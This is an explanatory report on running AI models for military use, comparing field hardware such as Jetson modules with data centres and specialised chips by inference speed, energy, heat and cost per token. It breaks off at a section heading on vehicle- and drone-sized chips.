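# Inference speed, cost and edge hardware in the military adoption of AI

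## What is AI inference, and where does a military run it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer weapons in the last seconds of flight, sort intelligence reports and draft staff papers. Each use relies on a model, a large set of numbers (called parameters) that a computer has adjusted until they turn inputs such as images or text into useful outputs. This adjustment is called training. Inference is running the finished model on a new image or question, and it happens every time someone uses the model. The computer that runs the model may fill a building thousands of kilometres from the fighting or be small enough to fit on a drone. Its location affects how much power it has, how quickly an answer arrives and whether an enemy can cut off access to it by jamming.

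Training takes far more computing than any single answer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable available) takes about 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot reply about 10¹⁴, so one training run takes as much computing as roughly a trillion replies. A developer trains the model once, in a large data centre, and the result is a file that anyone who has it can copy and run. An army can license such a model, or download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the parameters, but it still has to run the model every day, wherever its people need the answers. Across the whole industry, this repeated use now consumes more energy than training. The International Energy Agency (IEA), quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*, found that the balance "has already shifted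 decisively from training to inference".

### Language models and vision models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two stages. In the prefill stage, the computer runs the whole prompt through the model and stores intermediate results for each token. In the decoding stage, it produces the reply one token at a time, with one pass through the model for each. The stored results save it from reprocessing the whole text on every pass. The user first waits for any network delay and the prefill, then for the decoding. A 300-token reply takes about 300 passes, or half a minute of decoding at ten tokens a second.

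The vision models that militaries put on drones are simpler to run than language models. A single pass over a camera frame gives a list of objects and their positions. Chen and colleagues note that conventional networks often assume inputs and outputs of fixed size, so an engineer can work out beforehand how long each frame will take. With a language model, nobody knows in advance how long the reply will be or how much memory the stored results will fill.

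The two kinds of AI therefore need different measures. Cost per token is the price of hardware, energy and upkeep divided by the number of tokens produced. It is a good measure for a chatbot but doesn't apply to an object detector, which produces no tokens. The useful figures for vision are frames per second, energy per frame and latency, the delay between a sensor reading (or a request) and the usable answer. Both sets of figures apply to vision-language models, which convert images into a form that a language model can process and then answer in tokens.

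The Observation Post's *Edge AI on the Battlefield* (2026), a defence newsletter article, gives approximate figures for computer vision. The last column shows energy per frame, which is power divided by frame rate.

| Computer | Frames per second | Power | Energy per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 hobby board, main processor only | 2 | 8 W | 4 J |
| The same board with a Hailo-8L AI chip | 30 | 12 W | 0.4 J |
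| Laptop with an RTX 4060 graphics chip | 800 | 115 W | 0.14 J |
| A100 data-centre chip, reached by satellite | 5,000 | 400 W | 0.08 J |

The data-centre chip easily uses the least energy per frame, but reaching it by satellite adds a delay of 250 milliseconds, and it is useless when the link is down. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels five metres during that delay, which is enough for a weapon to miss it. The small board with the AI chip finishes a frame about every 33 milliseconds, in which time the car moves less than a metre. A single drone also gains little from the data-centre chip's 5,000 frames per second, since its camera delivers only a few dozen. The spare capacity is useful only when many users share the chip, which requires links.

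Distance matters much less for text. A quarter of a second of satellite delay adds less than one per cent to a reply that takes half a minute to generate. A staff officer using a chatbot needs a connection, but it hardly matters whether it is fast.

### Four places to run a model

Edge computing means processing data on or near the device that collects it, and edge AI means running models there. The hardware ranges from a server on a warship to a circuit board on a small drone. It helps to separate four places where a military runs models, each with its own limits on size, weight and power.

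Data centres hold the most computing and run nearly all frontier models. According to the IEA, a conventional one draws 10 to 25 megawatts and a very large AI site more than 100. Server racks are also drawing more power, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single rack, as big as a large refrigerator, could have the peak demand of 65 households. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Users connect to data centres over fibre or satellite. The most familiar military example is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. Oliverio's *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil added ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

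Computers in a field command post typically draw a few hundred watts each. One rugged server, the ATMOS-2, weighs 14 pounds (about 6 kg), draws less than 500 watts and runs from a vehicle's 24-to-28-volt supply, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Mil-spec edge rugged computer for command posts and artificial intelligence* (2025). It has a single graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. Its maker, Core Systems (2026), has since won a contract to supply it to a US Army programme that equips brigades and smaller units, and says that a box of 15 to 35 pounds replaces server stacks weighing more than 250 pounds. The Washington Times (2026) reported a larger example, a portable data centre that the firm Armada had fielded aboard a US Navy warship as an intelligence server. Machines like these can serve nearby troops over local networks and reach the rear by satellite,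 and the local service can continue if the satellite link fails.

Laptops and vehicle computers come next. The laptop chip in the table draws about 115 watts. NVIDIA (2026) lists its T5000 module for robots and other machines at 40 to 130 watts and the smaller T4000 at 40 to 70. A vehicle's engine can supply that much power for as long as it has fuel. Once a model is loaded, the computer can run it without a network connection.

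On a small drone, the computer shares a battery with the motors. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a typical module of this class, uses 25 watts (Oitzman, 2024, *Jetson Orin Nano Super developer kit available from NVIDIA*). A 100-megawatt data centre has four million times that power. According to NVIDIA, the module can read 102 gigabytes a second from its memory, and this memory bandwidth is a major limit on how fast it could run a language model. The drone usually communicates with its operator by radio, and electronic warfare (jamming, spoofing or interception) can break that link.

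Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the US Army's command systems, said in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that AI at the strategic level is "almost entirely unconstrained by store and compute", but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

The effect of losing a communications link depends on the kind of AI. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026), sorts military systems by their need for power and for communications. Swarm tools that load their plans before a mission need little of either. Onboard vision needs steady computing power but hardly any bandwidth. Decision aids built on language models rely on distant servers and degrade quickly when the link is lost. Mako thinks the most exposed platforms are small reconnaissance drones and uncrewed boats, which have little power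 and depend on patchy satellite coverage. Large crewed ships and aircraft generate enough electricity to run models on board. Mako writes that in recent Pacific exercises, drones that lost their links switched to onboard processing and drained batteries that had previously lasted for hours. The essay gives no figures for power use or flight time, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The case for computing at the edge

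Jacob Wentz makes the military argument for edge AI in *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his account of the usual way to find a target, a drone detects movement and streams video to a command node dozens of miles away, which runs its algorithms and passes the result to the artillery. Each transmission takes time and uses radio signals, which both sides jam in Ukraine. Russian forces have jammed satellite navigation across whole areas. Radio signals also reveal the sender's location. Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly a command post can be destroyed once its emissions reveal it.

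Running the model at the sensor makes a military less dependent on its network. For example, a radar that classifies an incoming drone by itself can warn its crew when the network is down, and it only has to transmit a short message instead of a stream of raw data. This is practical because the heavy computing happens beforehand, when the model is trained in a data centre. Engineers can then compress a small model with one narrow job until it fits on a cheap processor.

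Wentz recommends a hybrid of central command and edge AI, in which headquarters still makes the decisions and forward units have enough autonomy to carry on when the link drops. Wentz also calls the attention that frontier models receive "justified". The essay's evidence is mostly illustrative. On China's drone swarms, for instance, CSIS concedes that nobody can tell how much processing happens on board. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require continuous human oversight, a gap that matters more when a weapon can act with no link to its operator.

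### Does hardware decide uptake?

One explanation of military uptake of AI puts hardware first. In its strong form, armed forces adopt AI in the order in which it becomes fast and cheap enough on equipment they have in the field, and a leap in what the best models can do changes little until then. In its weak form, speed and cost only set a minimum. A model that falls short of it is useless however capable it is, because it answers too late, drains the battery or needs a link that the enemy has jammed. Among models that meet the minimum, other factors may decide which are adopted. The minimum also differs by task. Guiding a drone onto a moving car allows a fraction of a second and a few tens of watts, while a summary for a headquarters can take half a minute and use a building full of chips.

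Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argues that no country can hold a lead in AI by discovery alone. In *You Can't Stockpile AI*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Dotterrer (2026) writes that open-weight models trail the best ones by about three months, and that frontier capabilities reach consumer-grade hardware within twelve. In this view, the advantage goes to whoever can put a widely available model to use first, which depends partly on having computers where the fighting is, on ships and aircraft and at forward bases with poor communications. A model that performs well in a Virginia data centre, Dotterrer writes, is "operationally irrelevant if it cannot run on the hardware available in the field".

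On a close reading, this is the weak claim, since Dotterrer says that many military applications will run in commercial data centres and applies the test to a "distinct subset" that cannot. The twelve-month figure also fits poorly with the strong claim. If frontier abilities reach ordinary hardware within a year, then progress at the frontier largely determines what fielded machines can do a little later, and hardware mostly delays those abilities rather than ruling them out. The delay may be longer for drones, since consumer-grade hardware can mean a desktop graphics card that draws hundreds of watts. The essay ends with a different judgement, that the contest "ultimately reduces to organizational speed".

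Two rival explanations account for how quickly militaries adopt AI. The institutional view is that approval rules, budgets, training and command habits set the pace, regardless of which models and computers are on sale. The ability view is that forces adopt AI once models become good enough at work that matters to them, and the hardware follows.

The three explanations can be told apart when one factor changes and the others stay the same. In the Pacific, the model can be the same as elsewhere while the computing differs. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) follows Bala Selvam, who became chief technical officer of the US special operations command there in early 2025. In the United States, Europe and the Middle East, Selvam said, "you had all the compute you needed". The Pacific headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles (14,500 km) from its second-largest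 data centre, a distance that light in an optical fibre takes about 70 milliseconds to cover. Selvam and Amazon's cloud division now plan small clusters for battalions instead of bigger ones for whole divisions. If hardware determines adoption, units in the Pacific should use less AI than units elsewhere until the clusters arrive, and catch up afterwards. If the model's ability determines it, use should jump in every theatre when a better model comes out, even if the equipment stays the same. In the same pilot, Selvam also found commanders who asked for "the AI" but could not name the task it was for, which gives some support to the institutional explanation.

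Cases where adoption lagged even though a good enough model and a suitable computer were available would support the institutional view. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023, by Ostrovsky's figures, and its military version reached GenAI.mil in August 2026. Both serve people at a desk with a network connection, so a shortage of field hardware cannot explain the three-year gap, although the models also improved a great deal in that time. Software approvals are a clearer test. Small Wars Journal reports that a program cleared by the Air Force often has to restart the approval process before it can run on a Navy ship. That delay is institutional when the code and the computer are alike and only the service differs.

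When a unit has no suitable computer, it is harder to separate hardware causes of delay from institutional ones, because buying a computer is an institutional decision. If a machine that could run the model within the unit's power budget was on sale at the time, the buyer was responsible for the delay.

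## What sets the speed and cost of a model on a field device?

A buyer can estimate how fast a language model will run on a small computer before paying for either, using the makers' published figures for the model's size and the speed of the computer's memory and arithmetic. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano Super, the 25-watt drone-class module from the previous section, has 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, reads 102 GB a second from it, and performs at most 17 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Suppose a soldier loads Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (also called weights), in a version that stores each weight in 4 bits (half a byte). The model then takes up about 4 GB. The soldier gives it a 1,000-token patrol report and asks for a 200-token summary.

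### One answer, step by step

The computer first copies the model's weights from storage into memory. In *LazyWeights*, Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) used an SD card that delivered 70 megabytes a second and a USB stick that delivered 317. At those speeds, loading 4 GB of weights takes nearly a minute from the card and 13 seconds from the stick. The weights then stay in memory, so loading delays only the first answer, unless the operator switches the computer off between questions to save the battery.

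A model that does not fit in memory takes longer to generate every token. Sanyal and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on an older Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory. A version of about 5 GB did not fit, so the computer had to keep fetching weights from the USB stick, and each token took 22.6 seconds. A 200-token answer would have taken an hour and a quarter. A 3.3 GB version took 1.9 seconds per token.

The computer next reads the prompt, a stage called prefill, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast it can do arithmetic. Each token needs about two calculations per weight, so 1,000 tokens need 16 trillion, or about one second at the module's peak. Memory speed matters little, because the computer processes the prompt's tokens together and fetches each weight once for all of them. Real devices fall well short of the peak. *CLONE* (Tian, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Jetson Orin NX, a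 larger related module, took 0.26 seconds to read 128 tokens and 1.9 seconds to read 1,024 when running Gemma 2B, a model about a quarter the size of the soldier's. The soldier's 8-billion-parameter model would probably need several seconds to read the patrol report.

Then the computer writes the summary, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Each token takes its own pass through the model, so the computer has to read all 4 GB of weights again every time. That takes about 39 milliseconds, while the 16 billion calculations take about one. The arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting, which is the usual state of on-device decoding according to *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026). Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, turn this into a simple ceiling:

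tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

For the soldier's module, 102 ÷ 4 gives a ceiling of about 25 tokens a second, so the 200-token summary takes at least 8 seconds, plus the time to read the report. Patel and Singh calculate ceilings for a model of the same size on other hardware, with 19 tokens a second on a flagship phone and 838 on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 35 GB, more than four times the module's memory. Even if it fitted, it would write at most three tokens a second.

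Faster arithmetic does not raise this ceiling, as both published tests and NVIDIA's product claims indicate. *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an edge chip with 64 GB/s of bandwidth produced 30 tokens a second with a 1.67 GB model and 9.84 with a 5.39 GB model. The larger model was 3.2 times the size and 3.0 times as slow, and the chip used 78 to 83 per cent of its peak bandwidth in both tests. NVIDIA's successor module, the Orin Nano 2, is rated at 78 trillion operations a second, about a sixth more than the Super's 67. NVIDIA nonetheless promises twice the inference performance, which it credits to better arithmetic units and higher memory bandwidth.

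The formula assumes that each pass through the weights yields one token for one user, and software can improve on both. In speculative decoding, the computer guesses several tokens ahead and checks all the guesses in a single pass. Sanyal and colleagues drew their guesses from phrases already in the prompt and the answer, and got 1.7 to 2.4 tokens per pass. This method should work well for summaries, which repeat much of their source. With batching, the computer answers several people at once and uses each pass through the weights for all of them. Arya and Simmhan (2025), in *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators*, ran Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a 60-watt module with 64 GB of memory. Processing 128 prompts at once instead of one raised total throughput from 25 to 956 tokens a second, counting prompts as well as answers,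 but increased the wait for a full answer from 3.7 to 12.9 seconds. Batching can therefore help a command post with many users, but it doesn't speed up the answer to a single soldier's question.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

An 8-billion-parameter model fits on the module only with quantization. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which would make this model 16 GB. To store each weight in 4 bits, a program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. The chip later multiplies each stored level by its block's scale to approximate the original weight. The scales also take up space, and some formats keep sensitive weights at higher precision. Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* that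 Q4_K_M, a popular "4-bit" format, averages about 4.8 bits per weight. In that format the soldier's model takes 4.8 GB and the ceiling drops from 25 tokens a second to 21.

Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. Arya and Simmhan measured the loss using perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). On Wikipedia text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.91 at 16 bits, 6.00 at 8 bits and 6.30 at 4 bits. Perplexity rose less for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 4.99 to 5.08. These losses are modest, but they were measured on general prose and don't show how well a compressed model handles grid references, unit designations or a second language.

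Using fewer bits per weight can make a model slower. In the same tests, small models ran 62 per cent slower at 8 bits than at 16, because the software spent extra time converting the numbers before calculating with them. Sanyal and colleagues found something similar on the Orin Nano Super with Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, which took 44 milliseconds per token at 4.1 bits per weight and 35 at 4.3. The ceiling assumes that the chip can unpack the weights as fast as they arrive, but some formats are slow to unpack.

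### Long prompts and partly used models

The key-value cache holds the results stored during prefill, and the computer rereads all of it for each token it writes. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes up 131 kilobytes for each token of context, the product of 32 layers, 8 sets of stored results per layer, 128 numbers per set, 2 kinds of result and 2 bytes per number. Patel and Singh put the total at 537 megabytes for a 4,000-token context and 17.2 GB for 128,000 tokens. The older Llama 7B needs half a megabyte per token, four times as much, because each of its layers stores 32 sets instead of 8.

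The cache therefore slows writing as well as taking up memory. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the shortest possible time per token as the size of the weights plus the cache, divided by the bandwidth. With 4,000 tokens of context, the soldier's maximum speed falls from 25 tokens a second to about 22. At roughly 30,000 tokens, the weights and cache would fill all 8 GB of memory, even if the operating system used none. The device could handle a single patrol report, but not a week of them in one prompt.

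A mixture-of-experts model reads only part of its weights for each token. A small component called a router sends the token to a few groups of weights, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. At 4 bits it takes up 23 GB but reads about 6.5 GB per token. On the AGX Orin, with 205 GB/s of bandwidth, it can generate at most about 32 tokens a second, against 9 for an ordinary model of the same total size. The whole model still has to sit in memory, since the next token may need any expert, so the design doesn't help on a module with 8 GB. Patel and Singh found no mixture-of-experts model that was practical within 10 watts and 8 GB. Engineers can keep the experts in flash storage and fetch them on demand, but storage is far slower than memory, as the Mistral test on the Jetson Nano showed.

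### Measured speed and energy

The speed of 25 tokens a second is idealised, and so is the energy use of one joule per token, which assumes a power draw of 25 watts. At those rates, a 100 watt-hour battery, which holds 360,000 joules, would last four hours and produce 360,000 tokens, or 1,800 summaries as long as the soldier's. The table compares these figures with measurements on 4-bit models, except for Mistral 7B, which used 3.6 bits. The last column estimates the output from the same 100 watt-hours at the measured energy per token.

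| Device and model | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Tokens from 100 Wh | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super, 8B model (idealised) | 25 | 1.0 | 360,000 | calculated |
| Orin Nano Super, Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | not given | – | NVIDIA |
| Orin Nano Super, Mistral 7B | 13 | 1.6 | 220,000 | Sanyal and colleagues |
| Orin Nano Super, Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 29 | 0.69 | 520,000 | Sanyal and colleagues |
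| Orin Nano Super, SmolLM 1.7B | 42 | 0.38 | 960,000 | Sanyal and colleagues |
| Orin Nano Super, Llama 3.2 3B | 6.3 | 1.7 | 210,000 | Renney and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H chip, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 6.3 | 0.88 | 410,000 | Renney and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 35 | 10,000 | Renney and colleagues |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 on battery, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 132 | 0.30 (graphics chip only) | 1,200,000 | Tummalapalli and colleagues |

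NVIDIA, which sells the module, reached three-quarters of the ceiling. Sanyal and colleagues used only 40 to 64 per cent of the bandwidth with their own software. The widest gap is between two tests of Llama 3.2 3B on the same module. NVIDIA reports 43 tokens a second, while Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) measured 6.3 in *Cloud to Edge*. Their timing included reading the prompt, which accounts for a small part of the difference. They ran the model in Ollama, a popular general-purpose program, while NVIDIA used one that compiles the model for the particular chip. Their board also drew only 12 to 13 watts, so it may not have been in its fastest mode. A military unit could lose more speed by installing the wrong software than by buying a cheaper module.

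The energy figures need similar care. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.27 joules per token for a Raspberry Pi with the Hailo chip, a third of what Renney and colleagues measured at nearly the same speed. The lower figure probably misses part of the consumption, because it implies an average draw of 1.9 watts for the whole system, but the paper lists the board's idle power as about 3.5 watts. For the laptop, the paper counts only the graphics chip's energy use. Twenty answers totalling about 36,000 tokens used 12 per cent of the laptop's charge, so a full charge would produce about 300,000 tokens. The paper estimates two to three hours of continuous use on battery, but a 12 per cent drain in under six minutes implies about 45 minutes.

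### Heat and batteries

Benchmarks that last a few seconds miss the effect of heat. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model for two and a half hours on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48°C. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6°C and began to slow down to avoid damage. The wait for the first token later reached 2.43 times its average, while the time for each further token reached only 1.11 times its average. This fits the two limits described above, since a hot chip lowers the clock speed of its processors, which slows prompt reading most, while writing depends mainly on memory. The chamber's heat is realistic for military use, as computers in vehicle compartments can face 61 to 80°C in direct sun.

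Phones have no fans, so they slow down sooner. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues at a room temperature of 22°C, an iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens a second and settled at 24 after 16 answers in a row. A Samsung S24 Ultra lost 15 per cent of its speed, but only after the researchers split its prompt into small pieces to keep it cool, which helped stretch the time it took to read 258 tokens to 91 seconds. A planner should use the speed measured after half an hour of work in the heat where the unit will operate.

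Slowing the chip lowers its power draw but saves less energy than that suggests, because each answer takes longer. Arya and Simmhan cut the AGX Orin's graphics clock by 38 per cent, which lowered power by 28 per cent but lengthened answers by about 26 per cent, so the energy per answer fell only slightly. When they cut the memory clock to a fifth, power halved, but answers took so much longer that total energy rose by 72 per cent. Reading data from memory also uses a lot of energy. Sanyal and colleagues measured about 90 picojoules for each byte read from the Orin Nano Super's memory, so fetching 4 GB takes 0.36 joules, over a third of the idealised joule per token. A smaller model has less data to read, so it saves both time and battery.

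A computer also uses power when it isn't running a model. A Raspberry Pi idling at 3.5 watts would drain a 100 watt-hour battery in a little over a day. That battery would weigh between 0.4 and 1.1 kg, based on the 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram that Renney and colleagues give for drone batteries. This is negligible for a vehicle but a heavy load for a small drone.

### Cost per token on owned hardware

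When a force owns the computer, it pays most of the cost before the first token, so the cost per token depends on how many tokens the machine generates in its life. Running continuously for three years at 25 tokens a second, the module would generate about 2.4 billion tokens. At its launch price of $249, that is about $0.11 per million tokens. If it is busy 1 per cent of the time, the cost rises to about $11 per million. That is 14 minutes of use a day, enough for a little over a hundred 200-token answers, which is a plausible load for a small headquarters.

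Both figures are idealised and leave out electricity, spare parts, a rugged case and maintenance staff. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one joule per token adds about 4 cents per million tokens, and power from a field generator would cost more. Notebookcheck reports that NVIDIA raised the price of the kit from $249 to $399, which raises the two figures to $0.17 and $17, or to $0.22 and $22 at the measured 19 tokens a second.

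Data centres use much more expensive equipment. Arya and Simmhan price a server with an older NVIDIA graphics chip at over $10,000 and say that newer chips such as the H100 cost five to ten times as much. At a price of $50,000 and the H100's ceiling of 838 tokens a second for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model, three years of constant use would cost about $0.63 per million tokens, several times the module's figure. But data centres serve many users at once. If each pass through the weights serves 32 users, the cost falls to about 2 cents per million tokens, and having customers in many time zones makes it much easier to keep the machine busy.

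The local device is cheaper per token only if it is busy enough. At the $399 price, the share of time it must run to break even is $0.17 divided by the data centre's price per million tokens. Against a service that charges $1, it would have to run 17 per cent of the time, or four hours a day. Against one that charges $10, it would need only 24 minutes a day, although at that price the customer would probably be getting a much more capable model. Even a module that sits idle 99 per cent of the time costs only $399, so the price per token is unlikely to stop a headquarters from buying one.

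### When a local computer beats a data centre

The local module can return text sooner than a remote server when both the prompt and the output are very short. In the 250 milliseconds that the satellite link from the previous section adds to a request, the module can write about six tokens, enough for a one-word label or a yes-or-no answer. A 200-token summary takes the module 8 seconds, while an H100 at its ceiling would need a quarter of a second plus the link delay. Image models can also respond sooner on the module. By NVIDIA's measurements, it runs a standard image classifier at 158 frames a second, or 6 milliseconds a frame. It runs Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, at about 6 frames a second, or 160 milliseconds a frame, which is still less than the satellite delay.

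Khatib and colleagues compared an AGX Orin with a nearby server that had a graphics chip, to test how a slow connection affects the choice between them. The server was faster for every model. When they added an assumed delay of 30 or 60 milliseconds to each token from the server, the Orin became competitive for quick replies, but the server remained the better choice for the more accurate models. A steady link should slow the server less than this, because it delays the first token and the rest follow in a stream. A jammed link that keeps dropping out could slow it far more.

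The local computer costs less than the remote service if it runs for hours a day or if the remote service is expensive. A single analyst's questions will not use it that much, but a program that sorts every intercepted message as it arrives might.

For most staff work, where a few people ask for long answers over a working connection, a data centre is faster and usually cheaper than a field module. It can also run models too large for any field computer. The remaining reason to own the module is that it keeps working when the connection fails.

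## Do specialised inference chips help in the field?

A field computer generates text slowly because its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Several companies sell inference accelerators, which are chips designed mainly to run trained models. These chips shorten the wait or use less power. The fastest, from the American firms Groq and Cerebras, are in data centres, so soldiers can use them only over a network. Hailo, Blaize and EdgeCortix make low-power chips that fit inside the cameras, handheld computers and drones a unit takes with it.

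### Why one user leaves a graphics processor idle

A chip wastes capacity when it can do more calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory than the model needs for that byte. The Jetson Orin Nano Super module can do about 167, but writing text with a 4-bit model needs only four, so its arithmetic units work about 2 per cent of the time.

A data centre can make up for slow memory by batching many people's requests, which keeps its arithmetic units from sitting idle, according to *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023). Keeping the module's arithmetic units busy would take about 40 people asking at once, which is rare on a patrol, and its 8 GB of memory would probably run out of room for their stored results before reaching that number.

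Graphics processors have become less suited to this kind of work. Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the peak 64-bit arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Much of that arithmetic is of little use to a language model. In the 2023 framework's simulations, halving a chip's arithmetic and on-chip buffers left it with 95.3 per cent of its original performance.

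Groq keeps the weights on the chip in static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast memory that ordinary processors use in small amounts for temporary storage. Groq (2024) specifies 80 terabytes a second for its first chip, nearly 800 times the module's bandwidth, and 188 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. The chip can therefore do 2.35 calculations for each byte it reads, and a model with 8-bit weights needs two, so the chip can stay busy with a single user. Groq has claimed that it outperforms graphics processors by 18 times on single requests but by only 2.5 times on large batches. The claim is reported in Futurum Group's *Groq’s US Army Entanglement Report*, a podcast whose hosts were early investors in Groq.

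Reading from on-chip memory also takes much less energy. Patel and Singh estimate that a read from external memory uses 100 to 1,000 times as much as one from SRAM. But SRAM leaks power whenever it is switched on. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) simulated chips with on-chip buffers of different sizes and found that buffer size largely determined total energy use, with the best results at 32 to 64 kilobytes. The simulated chips still fetched weights from external memory, so a larger buffer added leakage without removing the slow reads. Groq's design removes those reads, but its memory still leaks power when the chip is idle, so it suits a busy data centre better than battery-powered equipment.

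### Three hundred chips for one model

Each Groq chip holds only 0.23 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs 70 GB for its weights alone, so a buyer has to link 305 chips, each storing a slice of the model. The table compares Groq's first chip and its successor, which NVIDIA now sells, with the H100. The last column gives the upper limit for one user when the chips process their slices in turn.

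| Chip | Memory for weights | Bandwidth per chip | Chips for 70 GB | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 1 | 48 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 305 | 1,100 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 140 | 2,100 |

Real installations were bigger than this minimum because the chips also have to hold each user's stored results. SemiAnalysis' *Groq Inference Tokenomics* counted 576 chips in eight racks for Mixtral, the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section. tinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer who gave the same number for a demonstration of Llama 2 70B with 8-bit weights.

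Groq specifies an average of 185 watts per chip, so 305 chips draw about 56 kilowatts. The 100 watt-hour battery that could run the Jetson module for four hours would run them for six seconds. A large warship or a headquarters building could supply that much power, but a brigade's command post, with its 500-watt servers, could not. Even the soldier's 4 GB model from the previous section would need 18 chips and about 3.3 kilowatts, and Groq sold the chip only as part of a rack.

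Cerebras fits more memory onto one piece of silicon by using a whole wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. The chip is about the size of a dinner plate, and a system built around it draws many kilowatts. Ma and Patterson judge SRAM-only designs "insufficient" for today's language models, and write that both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory.

### Data-centre speeds in 2026

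OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens a second from a coding model running on Cerebras's third-generation wafer. The model is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI chose it for quick edits while the larger one works on long tasks. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* describes a demonstration in which the smaller model wrote a simple game in 9 seconds and the larger one took nearly 43. The model and the chip both contribute to that difference, so the test doesn't isolate the hardware. OpenAI also found that the chip was only one source of delay, and halved the time to the first token by reworking its software and connections.

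OpenAI still regards graphics processors as the cheapest way to produce tokens for broad use, and reserves Cerebras chips for work that needs very short delays. Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) notes that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that ran 2.5 times as fast. Cerebras, which sells fast inference, cites the price as evidence of demand. A military buyer can also read it as the premium for getting an answer seconds sooner.

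Groq's technology now reaches the market mainly through NVIDIA. On Christmas Eve 2025, NVIDIA agreed to pay $20 billion to license it and hire most of Groq's team, including its chief executive, Jonathan Ross (Goldman, 2026, *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups*). The licence is non-exclusive (CRN, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU … Into New Data Center Racks*), so Groq could carry on as a company. By October 2026, Groq planned to install NVIDIA's version of its own design, and former engineers were suing its board over the deal (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

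NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that this version, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. One rack links 256 chips with a total of 128 GB of SRAM and adds 12 terabytes of ordinary memory. It works beside a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin graphics processors, which do most of the processing of long prompts, while the Groq chips speed up output generation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, with 100,000 tokens of context. The deal thus turned Groq's chip from a competitor to the graphics processor into a supplement to it, and the product is still a data-centre rack.

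A soldier with a satellite link would not notice most of this speed. A 200-token summary takes 0.2 seconds to write at 1,000 tokens a second and 0.06 seconds at 3,431, but the link adds 0.25 seconds in both cases, and both speeds are faster than anyone can read. The gain is much larger when software agents write thousands of tokens of plans, code and checks before anyone sees a result. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens finishes in 20 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second, but takes over 13 minutes at the Jetson module's maximum of 25. Planning staffs with good connections are therefore the most likely military users of these systems.

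### Chips that fit a vehicle or a drone

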